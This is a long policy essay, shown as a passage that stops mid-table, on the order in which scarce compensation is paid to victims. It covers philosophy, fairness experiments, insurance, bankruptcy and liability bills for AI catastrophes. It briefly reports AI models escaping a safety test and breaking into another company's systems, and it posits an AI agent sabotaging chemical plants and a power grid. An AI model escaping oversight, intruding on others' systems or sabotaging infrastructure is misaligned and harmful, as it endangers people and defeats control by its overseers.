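Colombia pays many of the neediest victims first, while the 1992 Fund pays every claimant the same percentage. People who defend these rules disagree about what compensation is for. The needy have a strong case for going first if the purpose is to do as much good as possible with limited money, but it is less clear why a victim's poverty should matter if the purpose is to repair harm that someone else caused.

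The order of payment matters more when the shortfall is permanent, because paying one victim first can mean that another is never paid. At the UN Compensation Commission, where the shortfall was temporary, priority for small claims made companies wait, but they eventually got their awards in full.

### What 2,500 dollars does for different people

Money usually does more good for people who have little of it. Economists often express this with logarithmic utility, which the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. If someone has w dollars and receives a payment of p, the gain in well-being is

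ln(w + p) − ln(w) = ln(1 + p/w)

Suppose a worker fled Kuwait with savings of 2,500 dollars. The Commission's first payment of 2,500 dollars doubles those savings, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69, if benefit is measured by the logarithm of wealth. The same payment brings a household with 500,000 dollars a gain of 0.005. The worker's gain is about 139 times as large, and the household would need another 500,000 dollars to match it.

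A firm has no well-being of its own, so the calculation has to be based on its owners' gains. If a thousand shareholders with 250,000 dollars each divide the 2,500 dollars, they get 2.50 dollars each and their combined gain is 0.01. This total depends on the shareholders' wealth and hardly at all on their number. For a fishing cooperative whose members have 5,000 dollars each, the combined gain is about 0.5, close to the worker's.

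These ratios depend on the formula. If well-being rises with the square root of wealth instead, the worker gains only about 12 times as much as the rich household. But the worker is still paid first under any formula in which an extra dollar adds less to the well-being of people who have more.

The worker's advantage also shrinks with each payment. A second 2,500 dollars adds 0.41 and a third adds 0.29. The argument therefore supports a limited first payment more strongly than it supports paying small awards in full before anyone else is paid.

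Taken alone, the argument implies that a fund should ignore its awards and give the money to the poorest people in the world, whether or not they were victims. A fund therefore needs some other principle to explain why it pays only victims, and never more than their awards.

### The worst off, or as many as possible with enough

In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit set out the Priority View, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The weight depends on the recipient's well-being, not just their money as with logarithmic utility, so a severe injury can also raise a victim's priority.

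Suppose 2,500 dollars would add 2 units of well-being to the life of a driver who lost both legs, because care is expensive, and 3 units to the life of a healthy person who lost some savings. A fund that maximized total well-being would pay the healthy person first. The Priority View gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, so it would put the driver first if a unit of well-being for the driver counted more than one and a half times as much as a unit for the healthy person.

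The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether people have enough. In his example, ten people each need five units of something to survive, but there are only forty units. If each got four, all ten would die, while unequal shares could save eight. A compensation fund can face a milder version of this problem. If ten families each need $5,000 for a winter's rent and the fund has $40,000, paying each family $4,000 might leave all ten without a home.

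Parfit's and Frankfurt's views can conflict when a fund cannot fully help someone who is very badly off. Suppose a fund has 12,000 dollars. A woman with severe burns needs 30,000 dollars for treatment to have enough, and six other victims need 2,000 dollars each. Frankfurt holds that in a shortage as many people as possible should have enough, so the fund would pay the six. On Parfit's view, the fund might pay the woman because she is so much worse off, if 12,000 dollars would relieve some of her pain.

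Frankfurt and Parfit also disagree about people who already have enough. If a comfortable teacher and a millionaire are each waiting for 10,000 dollars, Frankfurt's view gives no reason to pay the teacher first. Parfit's view does give a reason, though a weaker one than it would give for paying someone in poverty first.

Frankfurt's view fits a fixed first payment followed by equal percentages, as in the American claims programmes that paid the first 1,000 dollars of each award in full. Parfit's view fits a percentage that falls gradually as claimants' circumstances improve. A fixed payment is much easier to run because the fund doesn't have to find out how well off each claimant is. But no single sum is enough for everyone. For example, 2,500 dollars that supports a healthy worker for a few months may pay for only a few days in hospital.

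### What the wrongdoer owes

Corrective justice is the idea that whoever wrongfully causes a loss must repair it. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that it makes no difference whether a good man has cheated a bad one or the reverse, because only the harm matters in law. The same reasoning makes wealth irrelevant. If a tanker wrecks a millionaire's boat and a fisherman's boat, the tanker's owner must replace both.

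If victims have a right to compensation, paying each of them the same percentage of their claim seems the natural approach when money runs short. It honours every victim's right to the same degree, and officials do not have to compare people's lives. Ranking victims by need looks more like welfare policy, paid for by those who rank lower.

The best argument against ranking victims by need is that it can make some victims bear the cost of poverty that neither they nor the wrongdoer caused. For example, two families might each lose a house worth 50,000 dollars, when one was already poor because of a failed harvest years earlier. If the fund has 50,000 dollars and gives it all to the poorer family, the other family gets nothing. A government could relieve the earlier poverty from taxes instead, which would spread the cost over millions of people. The argument is particularly strong when the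 shortfall is permanent.

The usual reply is that corrective justice requires the wrongdoer to repair every loss. When that is impossible, the fund needs some other basis for deciding which losses to leave unrepaired. It could pay everyone the same percentage of their loss, but treating dollars equally is different from treating people equally. Aristotle discussed proportional shares separately from corrective justice, as part of the distribution of common goods.

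Paying all victims the same percentage of their losses can also repair much more of the harm for some than for others. A company that receives 40 per cent of the price of ten lorries can buy four, but a person who needs an operation may be unable to have it with 40 per cent of its price.

This reply shows that corrective justice alone cannot settle the matter, but not that need should. A defender of equal percentages can still argue that people with equal rights should share a shortage equally. A fund can reasonably combine the two ideas by using awards to decide who may receive money and the most they can get, and using need to decide part of the order of payment. It should then leave something for everyone, since even the richest victim has a valid claim.

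The case for equal percentages also depends on who is paying. Tyler and Thorisdottir, in *A Psychological Perspective on Compensation for Harm*, argue against applying the standards of ordinary injury lawsuits directly to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, partly because the authorities that set it up had not caused the harm. Taxpayers who owe the victims nothing can reasonably direct their help to the neediest. Iraq, by contrast, was paying for losses from its own invasion, so Kuwait's oil company had a stronger objection to waiting than a rich claimant to a taxpayer-funded scheme would have.

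### Small claims as a sign of need

Few funds know how much their claimants own, so some use the size of the claim as a stand-in for need. RAND's *Designing Compensation Programs for Individuals and Households After Man-Made and Natural Disasters* notes that more accurate measures often slow payment, raise costs, or both.

The table ranks five imaginary claimants by the size of their award and by how much they would gain from $2,500 under logarithmic utility.

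| Claimant | Award (dollars) | Money left (dollars) | Gain from 2,500 dollars | Place if the smallest award comes first | Place by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich homeowner with broken windows | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.005 | 1 | 5 |
| Displaced worker | 4,000 | 2,500 | 0.69 | 2 | 2 |
| Farmer who lost everything | 60,000 | 1,000 | 1.25 | 3 | 1 |
| Driver who lost both legs | 900,000 | 5,000 | 0.41 | 4 | 3 |
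| Company | 5 million | 250,000 per shareholder | 0.01 | 5 | 4 |

Ranking victims by the size of their loss correctly puts the worker ahead of the company, but it also puts the rich homeowner ahead of everyone. The last column still understates the driver's need, because the formula counts only money and the driver must also pay for care out of the 5,000 dollars.

Claim size works best for deciding whom to pay first when the largest claims come from companies and governments, as they did at the UN Compensation Commission. It works much less well for ranking individuals, because a large award can mean either that the person was rich or that the injury was severe.

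A fund can avoid the worst mistakes by paying the first part of every award early, instead of paying the smallest awards first. The driver then gets 2,500 dollars at the same time as the worker. The fund can also make an early payment to everyone with a serious injury or a destroyed home, whom it can usually identify from their claims.

Whether to check people's finances as well depends on the kind of shortfall. Suppose a million people qualify for an early payment of 2,500 dollars, and 5 per cent of them are well off. Checking everyone at 100 dollars each would cost 100 million dollars and withhold 125 million from people who could wait. If the fund will pay everyone within five years, the checks only get that 125 million to other victims sooner, which is worth about 17 million at 3 per cent interest, so the fund would do better to pay some well-off people early. If the fund can never pay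 everyone, the checks could free up to 125 million for needier victims, and might just be worth their cost.

### Speed, further losses and public support

There is a case for paying small claims early even when the claimants aren't poor, because small claims are quick to decide, especially if the fund pays standard sums. Suppose officials need one week for a thousand small claims and fifty weeks for one company's claim. Starting with the small claims makes the company wait an extra week, while starting with the company makes a thousand people wait an extra fifty weeks. This is a very good reason to review small claims first, but not to pay them at a higher percentage.

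Early payment can also prevent further loss. If a fisherman needs 5,000 dollars for nets and would earn 500 dollars a month with them, a ten-month delay costs him as much as the nets. If the fund also compensates for lost income, the delay increases the awards and makes the shortfall worse.

This argument can favour a business over an individual. A boatyard that cannot pay its wages may close and put forty people out of work, while a retired couple waiting for the value of a damaged holiday home can probably wait another year. The argument does not explain why Congress put small businesses ahead of households in the War Claims Act, because Congress set that order in 1962, and a firm still in business seventeen years after the war had survived without the money.

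Paying many people soon may also win a fund political support. The American survey study *Victim compensation policy and white collar crime* measured how much people would pay for compensation programmes and found strong support for them, though part of it may have come from people who expected to benefit. Political support matters when lawmakers can add money, as Congress did for the September 11th fund in 2019, but much less when a bankrupt company has already handed over all it has.

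Popularity is a poor reason to choose one victim over another, though, because people with mild injuries can easily outnumber those with severe ones. An asbestos trust that tried to please as many claimants as possible would favour people with slight scarring over people dying of mesothelioma.

### What people think is fair

Economists have tested several division rules on students, who have usually favoured paying each claimant the same percentage of their claim. In *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2006) asked 59 students in Vienna how a neutral arbitrator should divide 2,050 money units between two people whose performance had earned them claims totalling 2,490. When the claims were 1,640 and 850, the students gave the larger claimant, on average, 65.2 per cent of the money, almost exactly the proportional share of 65.9 per cent.

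When the claims were 1,980 and 510, students gave the smaller claimant about 504 on average, which was nearly the whole claim. The proportional share would have been 420. But the answers varied widely. Of the 29 students who saw this version, 14 gave answers closest to the proportional rule and seven gave answers closest to the equal awards rule. In another group, 46 of 60 people ranked the proportional rule first after reading descriptions of four rules.

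The results changed when people bargained for themselves. Forty pairs earned their claims in a quiz, then had fifteen minutes to divide a sum too small to cover them. If they failed to agree, neither person got anything. In the 31 pairs that agreed, the better performer received 57 to 59 per cent on average, although a proportional split would have given 66 or 80 per cent, depending on the claims. The smaller claimant could block any deal, which probably mattered more than ideas of fairness. When victims negotiate the order of payment among themselves, the result may likewise reflect who can block a settlement, as when current asbestos claimants vote on a bankruptcy plan.

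In *Equality preference in the claims problem*, Bosmans and Schokkaert (2009) gave nine problems to 548 economics and business students in Belgium and Germany. Half divided a firm's reduced income among its three owners, who also had other income. The others divided a reduced pension budget among three pensioners. The proportional division was the most popular answer to every question in both versions, though only 36 per cent of the students given the firm version and 19 per cent of those given the pension version chose it all nine times.

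Students moved away from equal percentages when these would leave someone with very little. In one problem, three people were due 500, 2,000 and 3,500 euros a month, but only 3,000 was available. Equal percentages would have given the first person 250 euros. In the pension version, 40 per cent of students chose a more equal division than equal percentages would give, compared with 15 per cent in the firm version. Some wrote that everyone should have a minimum income, which is close to Frankfurt's view.

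Participants also disliked leaving anyone with nothing. In each problem that offered this option, no more than 5 per cent chose it. This suggests that people would accept a guaranteed first payment more readily than a rule that pays one group in full while another gets nothing. The study did not fully test strict priority, because every option gave larger claimants at least as much as smaller ones.

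The story behind a claim matters too. In *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims* (2009; journal version 2010), Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti gave 164 Spanish students six stories with the same numbers: claims of 49, 46 and 5, and only 20 to divide.

| Who is claiming | Equal awards | Proportional | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank depositors | 6% | 89% | 5% |
| Sons promised money by their father | 38% | 61% | 1% |
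| Charities promised more if their work matters more to society | 12% | 46% | 42% |

Herrero and colleagues had another 300 students play for money in groups of three. In one game, players earned more if they chose the same division rule as a majority of their group. By the last ten rounds, all three players had settled on the proportional rule 89 per cent of the time when the game came with a story about a bankrupt bank, and 66 per cent of the time without one. Fairness may not be the whole reason, because the proportional rule was also a convenient compromise. It was the best choice for the middle claimant and the second best for the other two.

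*Fairness in bankruptcy situations* (Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues, 2015, later published in *Management Science*) gives the clearest support for paying everyone the same percentage of their claim. In the experiment, 109 Norwegian students earned money by working for five small "firms", some of which then went bankrupt. The students also decided how to divide real money in bankruptcies where they had no stake. From 426 decisions, the researchers estimated that 85 per cent of the students favoured equal percentages, 12 per cent equal losses and 3 per cent equal awards.

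Individual decisions varied more than those figures suggest, because the estimate allows for mistakes. The arbitrators gave the smaller claimant nothing in 16 per cent of cases and half the money in 22 per cent. Even so, hardly any seemed to think small claims deserved special protection.

Surveys without real money are probably a reasonable guide to what people think is fair. *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) found that hypothetical questions about fairness gave nearly the same results as an experiment with real payments. A more serious problem is that the division experiments used students, whose claims came from work, savings, pensions or promises rather than injuries. Someone who earned twice as much in a quiz has an obvious case for twice the payment, but that reasoning doesn't carry over directly to injuries, which aren't earned.

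*Retrospection, Fairness, and Economic Shocks* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2022) reports a survey experiment in which Americans wanted disaster relief to depend on need and on how badly people were affected. A 2023 study by Alexander Max Bauer and colleagues, summarised on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, found that people rank survival above a decent life, and both above belonging and autonomy. But government relief is not a debt to particular victims, so these findings do not show how people would divide a fund between an injured person and a ruined business.

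Herrero and colleagues describe the closest evidence on illness, a 2001 survey about health care. Participants acting as impartial judges slightly preferred the equal losses rule, which favours the largest claims. That preference makes sense if a larger claim means a greater medical need, in which case a fund that paid the smallest claims first would pay the patients with the greatest need last.

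## How much money would there be after an AI catastrophe?

After a catastrophe caused by AI, there might be very little money for victims to share. The companies that develop the most capable AI models have little insurance compared with the damage some experts fear. No special fund exists to compensate victims, so they would have to collect from the companies themselves, competing with other creditors such as banks and suppliers.

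### What insurers would pay

In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had insurance of up to 300 million dollars for new kinds of AI risk, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS. Businesses that use AI can buy specialist policies, but these cover at most 25 to 50 million dollars per customer. Anthropic, another leading developer, agreed to settle a single copyright case for 1.5 billion dollars of its own money, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

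Ordinary business insurance still covers some bodily injuries and damage to physical property that AI causes, but this may not last. More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and by April state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. One insurer's wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, if a victim's lawsuit blames AI, the defendant could lose the insurance that would have paid the damages.

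Insurers can cover thousands of houses against fire because few burn on the same day, but a fault in a popular AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. They think private insurers could just about absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. Several of them work for insurers, including one that sells AI policies, so they know the market well but would also gain from its growth.

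Trout and colleagues also consider disasters with direct losses of hundreds of billions of dollars or more, such as a biological attack planned with AI's help. For comparison, they put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States at over $10 trillion. These figures indicate scale and are not forecasts. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) argues that the federal government should have insurers price severe AI scenarios, as it already does for terrorist attacks.

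The table shows how much of three possible losses each source of insurance could cover.

| Insurance | Loss of 10 billion dollars | Loss of 100 billion | Loss of 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist policy (50 million) | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| OpenAI's reported cover (300 million) | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| All private insurers together (taken as 20 billion) | 100% | 20% | 2% |

The last row shows how much cover insurers might be able to provide, but no developer is known to have bought nearly that much. Even a much smaller disaster would exhaust OpenAI's cover. If 100 people died, its 300 million dollars would provide at most 3 million for each death, even if the injured received nothing.

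Victims could also sue the business that used the AI system, but that business might recover very little from the developer. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose a hospital paid $2 million in fees over that period and owes $500 million to patients the system harmed. It could recover only $2 million from OpenAI, and might go bankrupt before paying the patients.

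### What a bankrupt developer would pay

A developer can pay claims only from its insurance and its own money. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive may keep some money away from other creditors, but it adds little new money unless outside insurers share the risk.

A developer's high market value would not help victims much if it disappeared in the catastrophe. Rented computers would go back to their owners. The most valuable thing left might be the AI model, which the government could forbid anyone to use or sell. PG&E's wildfire victims were better off in this respect because the company kept selling electricity and its shares kept some value. Google and Meta also have large businesses besides AI, so victims could probably collect more from them than from a company that sells only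 AI.

In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders are paid first, up to the value of their collateral. The costs of the bankruptcy, some wages and many taxes come next. People injured by the company are usually ordinary unsecured creditors, who share what is left with suppliers and unsecured lenders in proportion to what each is owed. Congress has given a few groups of injured people, such as victims of drunk drivers, priority over ordinary creditors, but it has not done so for victims of AI systems.

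Bankruptcy gives slower victims some protection by making it harder for the first people who win in court to take all the money. It halts most lawsuits against the company, and the court can often reverse payments made to particular creditors in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. A reorganisation plan can also give victims better terms than suppliers, but the suppliers can vote on it and object.

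AI developers need enormous amounts of computing power and often sign contracts to rent it for years ahead. A bankrupt developer could cancel those contracts. Its suppliers, whose claims could be very large, would then compete with victims for its remaining assets.

Most of the money promised in such contracts would probably not become a claim in bankruptcy. If a developer cancelled a contract, the supplier could sell the computing power to someone else and claim only its loss. The law also limits a landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' rent, which would reduce claims over leased data centres. But a catastrophe that made customers give up AI could leave suppliers with computers nobody wanted, and their losses could be very large.

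Suppose a developer has assets of 60 billion dollars after a catastrophe. Secured lenders take 25 billion, and another 5 billion goes to legal costs, wages and taxes. That leaves 30 billion for victims with awards of 100 billion. If there are no other ordinary creditors, each victim gets 30 per cent of their award. If suppliers also have claims of 100 billion, victims and suppliers each get 15 per cent of what they are owed. A victim with an award of 1 million dollars then receives 150,000 dollars instead of 300,000.

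### Should victims rank above lenders?

The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in *The Unsecured Creditor's Bargain* (1994) that people injured by a company should be paid before its secured lenders. A bank chooses its borrowers, sets an interest rate and can demand collateral, but people injured by a company never agreed to lend it anything. When a bank and a company agree on collateral, they reduce the amount that future victims can collect, and those victims have no say in the agreement.

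In *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy* (1996), Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued that a company can borrow more cheaply at its victims' expense by pledging its assets to a bank, because victims cannot charge it more in response. This gives the company less reason to avoid harming them. One remedy they discussed would treat a fixed part of each secured loan as an ordinary debt.

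The table shows different rankings for the developer with 60 billion dollars. Legal costs, wages and taxes still take the first 5 billion. Under the partial rule, a quarter of each secured loan counts as ordinary debt.

| Ranking | Victims receive | Secured lenders receive | Suppliers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| Lenders lose priority on a quarter of their loans | 18% | 79% | 18% |
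| Victims rank above suppliers but below lenders | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Victims rank above both | 55% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the partial rule adds little to victims' payments because suppliers share the gain. Moving victims ahead of suppliers doubles victims' payments without taking anything from secured lenders. For a developer with huge computing contracts, the rank of its suppliers may therefore matter more than the rank of its banks.

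The main objection to paying victims before secured lenders is that credit would cost more. Lenders would charge for the risk that victims might take their collateral, and some companies might be unable to borrow at all. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each year and lenders would lose everything, the fair charge on loans of 25 billion dollars is about 25 million a year. At 1 in 100, it is 250 million. This is a real cost, but victims already bear the same risk without being paid for it. Lenders could also reduce the risk by refusing to finance careless developers or by insisting on insurance.

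A harder problem is that developers could avoid the rule by renting computers instead of owning them, or by keeping valuable assets in a separate company that victims could not sue. Small suppliers would also struggle to bear the loss. A cleaning company owed $50,000 had no more control over the AI model than the victims did, so a fair rule might still pay the first part of each supplier's claim.

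### Proposals to provide more money

Several proposals would give victims something to collect besides a bankrupt developer's assets. None of those in the table sets an order of payment.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Is there a cap on developers' liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory insurance | The developer and its insurers | Yes |
| Government indemnity | Taxpayers, after a catastrophe | No figure proposed |
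| Shared residual liability | Other developers, after a catastrophe | No figure proposed |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, who put up the money in advance | No |
| Layered federal backstop | Insurers, then the industry, then the government | No figure proposed |

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting the liability rules for nuclear power to AI. The developer alone would be liable, even if it had been careful, and would have to carry insurance. Trout would cap liability well above what developers could pay on their own, but doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make them more careful.

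Under such a scheme, the total that victims receive is the smallest of three amounts:

min(L, K, A + I)

Suppose an AI catastrophe causes 300 billion dollars in losses and the developer's liability is capped at 200 billion, but the developer has only 30 billion of its own money left for victims and 20 billion of insurance. The victims would get 50 billion, and removing the cap would not increase that amount. Raising the insurance to 100 billion would bring them 130 billion. The duty to insure therefore matters more than the cap, as long as the cap is high.

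Insurance also has an advantage over giving victims higher priority in bankruptcy. A liability policy normally pays the people whom the company has harmed, so the company's banks and suppliers cannot claim a share. But private insurers could probably provide only a fraction of 100 billion dollars. Making liability exclusive would also prevent victims from suing a business that had used the AI system recklessly.

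*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure losses that private insurers cannot cover, in return for a fee that developers would pay before training each large model. The fee would depend on the computing power used and on estimates of the danger from a survey of experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted.

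If the experts estimated a 1-in-1,000 chance that a model would cause a disaster costing 500 billion dollars, a fee equal to the expected loss would be 500 million dollars. Trout would spend the fees on safety research and other public programmes, leaving no fund for victims. This is defensible, since the 500 million would cover only 0.1 per cent of the loss. But victims would then depend on the government to pay them after the disaster, and Trout accepts that no government could pay for a disaster that threatened human survival.

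Trout wrote the paper partly in reply to the law professor Gabriel Weil, who proposes making developers pay punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. Developers would then pay while they still had the money. But the punitive damages would normally go to the victims of the smaller accident, which might leave the developer with less money for the victims of a later disaster.

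Under shared residual liability, which Trout and colleagues discuss, the rest of the industry would pay what a bankrupt developer could not. The American nuclear industry already shares costs this way, but it can spread them over 95 reactors, while the AI industry has far fewer large companies. To raise 20 billion dollars, five surviving developers would each have to pay 4 billion, and a catastrophe that frightened customers and investors could weaken all five at once.

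A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, could collect some of the money beforehand. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes one that would also enforce safety standards, because each member's money would depend on the others' behaviour. For victims, a mutual with cash in hand would be much safer than a promise from companies that might all be in trouble. But the fund would take a long time to build up. If five developers each paid in 200 million dollars a year, it would take twenty years to collect 20 billion, ignoring investment income.

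Catastrophe bonds avoid that wait. Investors put money into a trust and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. The full sum is in the trust from the start, so nobody has to collect it from investors after the disaster. The high interest makes this cover expensive. If investors wanted 10 per cent a year above the normal interest rate, 10 billion dollars of cover would cost 1 billion a year. Trout and colleagues report that such bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber insurance market, and expect that investors would struggle to judge the risks of AI.

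CSIS recommends a federal backstop that combines several of these sources. Private insurance of roughly 500 million dollars would pay first, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and then the government. CSIS says Congress should prepare the scheme now but wait for better data before setting its size. The existing terrorism programme would not cover an accident, because it covers cyberattacks only if the Treasury certifies them as terrorism.

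If the pools held 20 billion dollars and losses were 100 billion, the government would have to pay about 80 billion. The proposal therefore helps victims most if the government's promise has no limit, or a very high one. A dispute over what counts as an AI catastrophe could also leave injured people waiting for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about 1.4 billion dollars of losses, and they settled only in January 2024.

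### Bills on liability

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, but it is unclear who would have to pay under that law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle how to divide responsibility between developers and users. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Weil has warned that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable".

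One small case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a safety test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two companies had no contract covering such an event. According to CSIS, Hugging Face asked for computing power worth 100 million dollars to help defend against such attacks, and OpenAI had not agreed by early September.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The act would make it much clearer whom to sue after a disaster that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, causes more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint, so victims could collect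 the whole amount from any developer whose work contributed to the harm.

Suppose one company trained a model, another modified it, and the victims are awarded 40 billion dollars. If the first company can pay only 5 billion, the victims are entitled to collect the other 35 billion from the second. If the second company has only 10 billion, they get 15 billion in total, or 37.5 per cent of their awards. The bill doesn't cap damages, but it also doesn't create a fund, require insurance or set an order of payment. It gives people six years to sue after discovering an injury, which helps those who fall ill late, but by then the developers might have nothing left.

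The state could seek penalties from the same companies, with no limit per violation when the disaster disrupts critical infrastructure. If a company went into liquidation, American bankruptcy law would generally rank those penalties below the victims' claims. Outside bankruptcy, a state that collected first could leave less for the victims, and the bill doesn't prevent this.

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the main federal law against hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agents could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Businesses operating the agents could be liable too. The bill would help a company whose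 systems an agent had damaged, but not someone who fell ill after an AI-assisted biological attack. Hawley's support for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would go further by making developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. It was a draft when Wu (2026) reported on it on 7 October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, and Stanciuc still described it as a draft three days later. Also on 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell outlined six principles for governing AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), but they would not affect compensation without further legislation. An earlier Senate bill, the AI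 LEAD Act of 2025, would let individuals and groups sue in federal court over harm from AI systems, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Making it easier to sue does not by itself bring in more money. Suppose a developer has 50 billion dollars for victims, and people with losses of 100 billion can prove that it was careless. They get 50 per cent of their losses. If a strict liability law removes the need for that proof, and people with another 100 billion in losses can then claim, everyone gets 25 per cent. This is fairer to people who were harmed but could not have shown what went wrong inside the company. However, the law needs compulsory insurance or a fund alongside it to pay for the extra claims.

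## Who should be paid first after an AI catastrophe?

Nobody appears to have published an order of payment for the victims of an AI catastrophe. The existing proposals deal mainly with who should pay and how much. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes charging riskier developers a larger share of what a failed competitor owes, but offers no rule for dividing the money among victims. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) compares compensation schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents and financial crises, but deliberately does not design one for AI.

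*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) comes closest to answering this question. It proposes guarantee schemes modelled on the funds that protect bank depositors, with the AI industry paying in advance. It lists coverage limits and means tests among the possible tools but recommends none of them, and it considers a crisis big enough to empty such a scheme very unlikely. It also describes the legal scholar Tracy Pearl's plan for a self-driving car crash fund that would compensate injuries and deaths in full but pay nothing for property damage. This is an extreme form of priority for injury, but Pearl designed the plan for ordinary crashes, where a tax on car sales could cover the compensation.

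The divisions below are therefore analysis, worked out on an invented case.

### A fund of 24 billion dollars

Suppose an AI agent sabotages chemical plants and a power grid, killing or gravely injuring 10,000 people. The award for each of these victims is 2 million dollars, and two million households are awarded 10,000 dollars each. Companies are owed 70 billion dollars and governments 40 billion, for a total of 150 billion across all claims.

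The fund has 24 billion. This is fairly optimistic, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about 20 billion as the amount of damage for which insurers could feasibly cover all or most of the loss. In the table, "injured person" includes the family of someone who died.

| Rule | Each injured person | Each household | All companies | All governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 320,000 (16%) | 1,600 (16%) | 11.2 billion | 6.4 billion |
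| Injury first | 2 million (100%) | 308 (3.1%) | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Injury first, up to two-thirds of the fund | 1.62 million (81%) | 597 (6%) | 4.2 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Equal rounds for individuals only | 400,000 (20%) | 10,000 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

Under the pro rata rule, companies and governments get almost three-quarters of the money. Under the injury-first rule, 10,000 people get 20 billion, which leaves 4 billion for the other 130 billion of awards.

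The two-thirds rule, which the HNS Convention uses for hazardous cargo, sets aside 16 billion for the injured. They are still owed 4 billion, and that balance shares the remaining 8 billion with everyone else's 130 billion. Each balance gets

8 / (4 + 130) ≈ 6 per cent

Under equal rounds, each household and each injured person receives the same sum until the households have their full 10,000 dollars, which costs 20.1 billion dollars. The remaining 3.9 billion goes to the injured, who each receive another 390,000 dollars.

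### Small claims against grave injuries

At the UN Compensation Commission, paying small claims first also meant paying injured people early, because the standard sum for a death or serious injury was only 2,500 dollars. In the AI case, an injured person's award is 200 times a household's, so paying small claims first conflicts with paying injured people first. Equal rounds cover every household's spoiled food and broken appliances, while someone who needs nursing for life gets a fifth of their award. Compared with paying injured people first, equal rounds give each household 9,692 dollars more and each injured person 1.6 million dollars less.

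There is a real argument for doing this. Suppose everyone has savings of 50,000 dollars and the fund measures benefit by the logarithm of wealth. The households' combined gain from the switch is

2,000,000 × ln(60,000 / 50,308) ≈ 352,000

and the injured people's combined loss is

10,000 × ln(2,050,000 / 450,000) ≈ 15,000

On this measure, the households gain about 23 times as much as the injured lose. But the formula counts the whole award as spare wealth. If 1.2 million dollars of it is for care and lost earnings, someone with 400,000 dollars has a third of what they need to live on, and the comparison with a household replacing a freezer is badly misleading.

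The same point suggests a compromise. The fund could first pay the part of each injury award that covers care and lost support, and then pay all individuals the same percentage of what they are still owed. If the first payment is 1.2 million dollars per injured person, it costs 12 billion in total. The 12 billion left in the fund covers about 43 per cent of the 28 billion still owed to individuals, so an injured person gets 1.54 million dollars in total and a household gets 4,286 dollars.

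This would also separate deaths from injuries, which most rules group together. Mexico's nuclear law, for example, gives priority to deaths along with total and partial disability, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. A dead parent's children need support, but the brother of a man who lived alone has a claim mainly for grief and could reasonably wait with the households.

### Who gains from each rival order

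The next table sets the compromise beside three other orders that a legislature might seriously consider.

| Order | Each injured person | Each household | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments last, everyone else pro rata | 436,000 | 2,182 | 15.3 billion |
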